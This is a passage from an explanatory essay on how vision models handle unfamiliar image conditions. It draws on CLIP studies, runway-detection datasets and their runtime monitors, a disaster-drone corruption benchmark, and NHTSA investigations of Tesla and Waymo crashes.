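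In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. At least 6.4 percent of the pruned dataset was still renditions. They then assembled 57 million images, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on them. On test sets cleaned in the same way, this model scored 17.8 percent on renditions, compared with 39.6 percent for a model trained on 57 million random LAION images. On photographs it scored slightly higher, 39.7 percent to 37.0.

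The ratio between the two models' rendition scores stayed at about 0.4 for most test sets as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions closed it, raising accuracy to 40.8 percent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say this directly challenges their 2023 conclusion. The two results are compatible if CLIP needs many pictures in the same style as the test pictures but not near-copies of them.

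Familiarity is only part of the explanation, though. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5 percent after training almost entirely on photographs. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1 percent, and adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3 percent. Variety therefore added about 11 points and direct exposure another 14. Variety didn't help at all on Quickdraw, a set of crude doodles.

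None of these experiments removed blur or noise from web data, so they support Li and colleagues' view of ImageNet-C only by analogy. The analogy may not hold, because noise leaves a photograph's shapes and colours largely in place, while a sketch replaces most of them. A model may therefore need less training on noisy images than on sketches.

### When familiarity is enough

A user arguably doesn't care why a model copes with blur. If an app labels phone photographs, which are common on the web, its owner needs to know how well the model performs on familiar material. This seems to make ImageNet-C more useful for such an app. The argument depends on the app's images resembling those on the web.

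Web training data probably contain few images like those from a camera in an aircraft cockpit, which films runways from one fixed position, through a wet windscreen, in weather when few people take pictures. The operator may also never publish the recordings. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roboflow100-VL* that some data will always be unfamiliar to web-trained models, because people keep it off the internet or create it after training ends. Their benchmark contains 100 object-detection datasets with concepts uncommon in web data, including datasets of aerial, thermal and X-ray images.

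GroundingDINO, a detector that finds whatever objects the user names, had an average precision of 49.2 on an earlier benchmark from the same public website and about 16 on this one. On some difficult medical datasets it scored below 2. Rare images explain only part of these low scores, because Robicheaux and colleagues also deliberately chose datasets with obscure class names. A model might locate an object correctly but fail to match it to the label "DIP".

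Wildlife cameras make a cleaner test, since the labels are ordinary words such as "dog" and "coyote". *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) reports that a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M labelled 33 percent of these images correctly, against 97 percent on PACS, a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Further training on images from other camera locations raised accuracy to 58.5 percent with the best single method. Including the test location in training raised it to 92 percent, so most of the images were readable. A team building a cockpit camera can probably expect something similar, with web training as a starting point and much of the accuracy coming from training on images from the actual camera.

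A model that has seen a corruption and a class separately in training may still fail when they appear together. The web has many images of fog and many of runways, but perhaps few of runways in fog. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to their varied training set, accuracy on sketches of the other classes fell slightly, from 30.1 to 28.1 percent. They suspected that the model had learned to predict only the sketched classes for any sketch. Replacing those sketches with sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9 percent, which supports that explanation. A model whose foggy training images mostly show mountains and bridges could in principle misclassify a foggy runway for the same reason.

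### Testing a model with secret training data

A shift missing from a benchmark may still be in a model's training data. ImageNet-C doesn't include hail, for example, but a web-scale model has probably trained on pictures of it, so good performance on hail would be weak evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar shifts. Testing that requires a shift missing from both the benchmark and the training data. Anyone can search LAION, but few outsiders can search the training data of a closed commercial model, so most testers of such a model can only estimate whether its training data contain a given shift. Familiarity is also a matter of degree, because a model that has never trained on hail may have trained on a lot of snow.

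Inventing new corruptions helps if they are strange enough to be unfamiliar to the model. Even a recent list can include familiar ones, such as the rotation, watermarks and overlaid text in the suite that Saxena and colleagues released in March 2026, all of which are common online. ImageNet-C-bar has a similar limit, since its designers measured its distance from ImageNet-C, not from images on the web. Very strange distortions, such as a mosaic of other people's photographs, have a different problem because cameras don't produce them.

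Another option is to choose corruptions for a particular use. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) has GPT-4o read a description of the use and pick suitable corruptions from a fixed list, with a majority vote over repeated runs. The choices were stable, but that doesn't show they were right, and the method can't find corruptions missing from the list.

Testers can also keep the list secret. This stops developers from tuning to it directly, but their training data may already contain the corruptions on it, such as fog. Developers can still get the test images if the model runs on their own servers, and they can tune to the list without seeing it if they get a score after every attempt. Testers can reduce both risks by running the model on separate machines, limiting the number of attempts and reporting only a total score.

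Even a secret list of corruptions becomes less useful over time, so it needs regular replacement. If scores drop after the list changes, the model could be worse or the new list could be harder. Running a few old models on the new list would distinguish these explanations, and publishing the retired list would let outsiders check the earlier results.

For a model that reveals its internal representations, Teterwak and colleagues offer a way to look for unfamiliar images without the training data. If $f_I(I)$ is CLIP's list of numbers for an image and $f_T(T)$ its list for the correct label, the alignment score is

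$$\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

Images from five test collections were split into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups at an alignment score of 0.21. After further training, the best single method was right on 84.7 percent of the well-aligned images and 57.1 percent of the poorly aligned ones. Some of the poorly aligned images are harder, since even models trained on the test conditions scored 91.0 percent on the well-aligned group and 75.8 percent on the other. The score is also partly circular for CLIP without further training, because CLIP chooses the label that aligns best with the image. The cockpit team can still use the score by labelling a few hundred frames from the actual camera and looking closely at those with low scores.

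## Evidence from use: aircraft landing, aerial search and public roads

An aircraft can land using a camera if a detector finds the runway in the image and software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners. Landing suits a failure catalogue better than most uses of computer vision because it involves only one class of object and engineers can specify the permitted flight path in numbers. Drone crews searching for missing people have less control over the conditions, and cars on public roads encounter a far wider range of conditions.

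### Runways under stated conditions

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) released about 110,000 labelled images of runways as seen from an approaching aircraft, covering 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports. They also stated the operating conditions that the images represent.

| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the runway threshold | 6,000 to 280 metres |
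| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | Up to 3° either way |
| Angle of the descent path | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | Up to 30° either way, narrowing to 15° at 4,500 metres and 10° at 2,500 metres |
| Runway markings | Must include the "piano", a row of stripes at the threshold |
| Weather | Optimal |

Bougacha and colleagues kept the weather restriction because some of the programs that produced the images can't show night or bad weather. An airline would need a wider range of conditions.

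Three virtual globes based on satellite pictures and two flight simulators generated the images from the same list of aircraft positions. A detector trained only on images from one simulator, X-Plane, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four programs, even though the stated conditions were the same. A detector trained on all five sources did best on average. All the images are simulated, so a real cockpit camera would be a new source that neither detector was trained on.

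Performance within the stated conditions partly carried over to conditions just outside them. A detector trained only on runways within those conditions found 4,632 of 8,178 runways (57 percent) slightly outside them. One trained on both kinds found 7,808 (95 percent).

Conditions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a landing system trained on LARD 2.0 by rotating 100 images by up to 10 degrees and scaling their contrast by a factor of 0.7 to 1.4. The typical position error was about 200 metres on unaltered images. When a program searched for the worst combination of rotation and contrast for each image, the median worst error passed 1,000 metres within two seconds. A standard attack that follows the gradient of the error got stuck at about 500 metres,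 so relying on it would have made the system seem much safer.

Some of those errors are missed runways rather than false positions, since Theau and Ducoffe counted each missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres. Adding 10 degrees of roll to an image that already shows a banked aircraft may also take the roll outside the permitted range.

### Three monitors and five corruptions

If a detector can't handle every condition, a monitor might at least reject the images the detector is likely to get wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) tested three monitors on runway images from the original LARD dataset.

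The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted landing cone. In flight, satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply these measurements. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) or edge content is extreme compared with the training images. The likely-error monitor records the ranges of the detector's internal values for correct detections during training, and rejects detections whose values fall outside them.

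The test set had 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that the detector had not trained on. Dario and colleagues counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed its box badly or reported a false runway. It was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. They report every result as a share of all images, and the table converts these shares to more familiar rates.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong images |
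|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Likely error | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another, since together they reject almost half of the images the detector gets wrong. But they also reject 39 percent of the images it gets right. Of all the images they reject, 24 percent are detector errors, compared with 20 percent if images were rejected at random. Only the likely-error monitor is clearly better than chance at finding mistakes, although the operating-conditions monitor is supposed to reject an aircraft outside the cone even when the detector is right.

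Dario and colleagues then applied five ImageNet-C corruptions at three severities. The operating-conditions monitor can't detect any of them, because they change the pixels but not the position and attitude data the monitor receives. Fog does violate the system's stated conditions, which require clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset has no weather records for the monitor to check. A visibility sensor on the aircraft could allow the monitor to detect fog, but not camera noise.

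The table shows how the other two monitors did at low, medium and high severity.

| Corruption | Wrong images caught by unfamiliar-input monitor | Correct images it rejected | Wrong images caught by likely-error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 85%, 99%, 100% | 80%, 98%, 100% | 23%, 28%, 34% |
| Defocus blur | 30%, 100%, 100% | 35%, 100%, 100% | 22%, 22%, 21% |
| Fog | 37%, 76%, 96% | 41%, 79%, 94% | 21%, 22%, 27% |
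| Frosted-glass blur | 19%, 16%, 70% | 20%, 22%, 73% | 18%, 16%, 20% |
| Gaussian noise | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 12%, 6%, 6% |

The unfamiliar-input monitor detects corrupted images, not the detector's errors. In light fog, the monitor rejected 41 percent of the images the detector got right and 37 percent of those the detector got wrong. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images should be rare in practice, but they conclude that the monitors reject too many images overall for use in a safety-critical system.

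The likely-error monitor was the best of the three on ordinary images but did badly on corrupted ones. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the monitor caught 6 percent of those errors, probably because it checks only the boxes that the detector reports and so has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway completely.

If the five corruptions are treated only as a list, these results are weak evidence about how a monitor would perform on a sixth. If failure means catching fewer than half of the wrong images at medium severity, the unfamiliar-input monitor fails on one of the five, frosted-glass blur. Even if the five were a random sample of corruption types, the 95 percent upper bound on the share it fails on would be about 66 percent.

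An engineer who knows how the monitor works can apply a sixth corruption to some images and check whether any of the four measurements moves outside its usual range, without running the detector. Heavy grain from a new image sensor would probably trigger the monitor. A slightly warped lens or a vehicle parked on the runway would hardly change the measurements, so the monitor would probably accept the image.

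### A corruption list for disasters

Agencies send out search drones after floods and storms, during wildfires and at night, but the standard test images for finding people from the air show calm, clear days. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, published a corruption list for this use in November 2026. They started from four kinds of disaster and modelled what each does to light:

- **Flood:** sun glint, muddy water and standing water.
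- **Wildfire:** smoke and firelit haze.
- **Storm:** rain, motion blur and low light.
- **Earthquake:** dust.

Each corruption has three severities. For eight of the nine, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose a measurable quantity, such as contrast for smoke or average brightness for low light, and checked on 20 images that it changed steadily in the expected direction as severity increased. They found no usable measure for rain and set its severity by the number of streaks. The low-light levels can also be expressed in photographic stops, each of which halves the light. The strongest level removes 4.47 stops and leaves 4.5 percent of the light, which they describe as a dim dusk. They didn't fit the levels to photographs of real disasters, so "severity 3 smoke" doesn't correspond to any particular fire.

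They tested three detectors with different designs on two sets of aerial photographs, HERIDAL and SARD. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on clear images and then kept it fixed, as a search team would have to. The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv11, one of the three detectors, found at the highest severity.

| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77 | 89 |
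| Rain | 6 | 86 |
| Smoke | 41 | 39 |
| Dust | 10 | 6 |
| Motion blur | 0.3 | 48 |
| Low light | 0 | 0 |

None of the three detectors found anyone in the strongest low light on either dataset. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this, because a score that covers all thresholds also fell almost to zero. Tests based on the older lists would have missed the failure, since darkness is missing from both ImageNet-C and the corrupted images released with SARD, which cover fog, snow, ice and motion blur. Testing with a list written for a particular use can therefore reveal a total failure that a general list would miss, although Vinaykumar and Kamasani had no systematic way to find the gaps in their own list. They also applied the corruptions one at a time, while a flood at night combines several.

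Corruptions that look alike can affect a detector very differently. On SARD, YOLOv11 found 39 percent of people in smoke but only 6 percent in dust, although both corruptions come from the same optical formula and have nearly the same contrast at the highest severity. They differ in colour and graininess, and nobody has tested which of these matters. Similar contrast is not enough to predict similar performance, but similarity might be if researchers measured it inside a network, as Mintun and colleagues did.

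The rain results differ between the datasets because the program scales rain streaks and blur to the size of the picture, and HERIDAL's pictures are much larger than SARD's. The strongest motion blur is 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, while most people in both are between about 32 and 96 pixels across. The same severity level is therefore several times worse on HERIDAL, relative to the size of a person.

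Part of the low-light failure comes from the training data. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors further on the two milder levels of low light, the detectors found 6 to 19 percent of people at the strongest level, which they had never been trained on. Averaged over the 24 other corrupted conditions, the extra training raised the share of people found by 3.7 percentage points for Faster R-CNN but lowered it by 4.3 points for RT-DETR.

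The gain did not carry over to real night photographs. In 300 of these, showing 759 people in total, YOLOv11 found 2 people before the extra training and 4 afterwards. But the photographs were city scenes from another dataset, and there was no daytime comparison, so the detector might have missed most of those people in daylight too.

A failure in the dark is also hard for an operator to notice. When the detectors found someone in a corrupted image, the box was usually still on the person, so the main failure was missing people altogether. A frame without boxes looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed someone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring ambient light on the drone, which is cheap and would warn the operator about this failure without relying on the detector.

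### Four failures on public roads

Road incidents involve whole vehicles, so a mistake in perception is only one possible cause. The table covers four cases with public records.

| Failure | Was the condition on a standard list? | Was perception the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas in glare, fog and dust | Yes | Probably, along with late or missing warnings |
| A Tesla and a white trailer, 2016 | Only loosely, as low contrast | Tesla said so, but the system's design also mattered |
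| Two Waymo cars and a towed pickup, 2023 | No | Apparently not; Waymo blamed prediction |
| Teslas running red lights | No unusual image condition reported | Unknown |

The visibility case is the most relevant to failure catalogues. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system also lost track of a vehicle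 ahead or never detected it.

These were ordinary conditions that existing taxonomies already cover. ImageNet-C includes fog, and ISO 34503 includes lighting and airborne particles, but the system apparently failed in these conditions anyway. The alleged defect is mainly a failure of monitoring, since NHTSA is asking why the system didn't recognise that its cameras were impaired and warn the driver in time. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to this monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it probably wouldn't have affected the other six.

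NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, describes this as a required step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026). In July the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, and it later extended the deadline for eight of the answers to September 23 (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

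In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla which visibility conditions the system can't recognise. Tesla can answer only for conditions that someone has thought of or that have already caused trouble. NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking, and why a 2024 update turned a visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A warning that goes off too often is a nuisance, and people want to soften it. The runway monitors faced the same trade-off.

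In the 2016 case, a Tesla using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, hit the side of a trailer crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said, according to the news site Teslarati, that the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a bright sky. A contrast corruption imitates this only crudely, because it fades the whole image, while in the crash one object blended into its background. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and noted that emergency braking systems of the time were not designed to handle crossing traffic reliably. Better cameras alone might therefore not have prevented the crash.

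In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo recalled its software in February 2024, saying the cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because its orientation didn't match the tow truck's. The cars had apparently detected the pickup, so even a perfect score on a corruption suite would not have prevented the collisions. The two collisions count as a single encounter with the sort of odd combination of ordinary things that Koopman expects in a heavy tail.

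The fourth case involves no reported fog, glare or damage to the image. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 after linking 58 incidents to FSD, including crashes in which cars ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. Electrek (2026) reported that the count had reached 80 by December, from 62 driver complaints, 14 Tesla reports and four media accounts. A car might run a red light because it missed the signal, matched the signal to the wrong lane or planned badly, and the count doesn't separate these causes.

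### What incident records leave out

Nobody has published how far the cars drove in poor visibility, so the nine crashes in those conditions can't be converted into a crash rate. Nine crashes would be alarming over a million miles, but much less so over a billion. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so even a full answer wouldn't provide the missing distance. The records also leave out the occasions when the driver took over in time.

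The count also depends on which crashes NHTSA considers relevant. For this investigation, it defines reduced visibility as a condition the vehicle can't clear, and notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may deal with darkness. A crash on a dark, rainy road might therefore not count, even though a vision engineer would list both conditions.

Reporting is uneven. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of November 2023 until June 2024. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's automated reports. Complaints have the opposite bias, since drivers may send in more once an investigation is in the news.

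Public records may also omit the cause. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes, also with redacted federal records. Engagement alone doesn't show that the system caused a crash, let alone that its cameras missed something.

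The most useful missing information for judging failure catalogues is how these systems scored on tests before the crashes. If FSD had done well in simulated fog and then failed in real fog, the test would be at fault. If it had done badly, or nobody had tested it, the decision to release it would be at fault. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust its training and test data contain, and how often its visibility monitor was right. The answers may never become public. Tesla requested confidentiality for its whole response to an earlier follow-up in the same investigation, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists.
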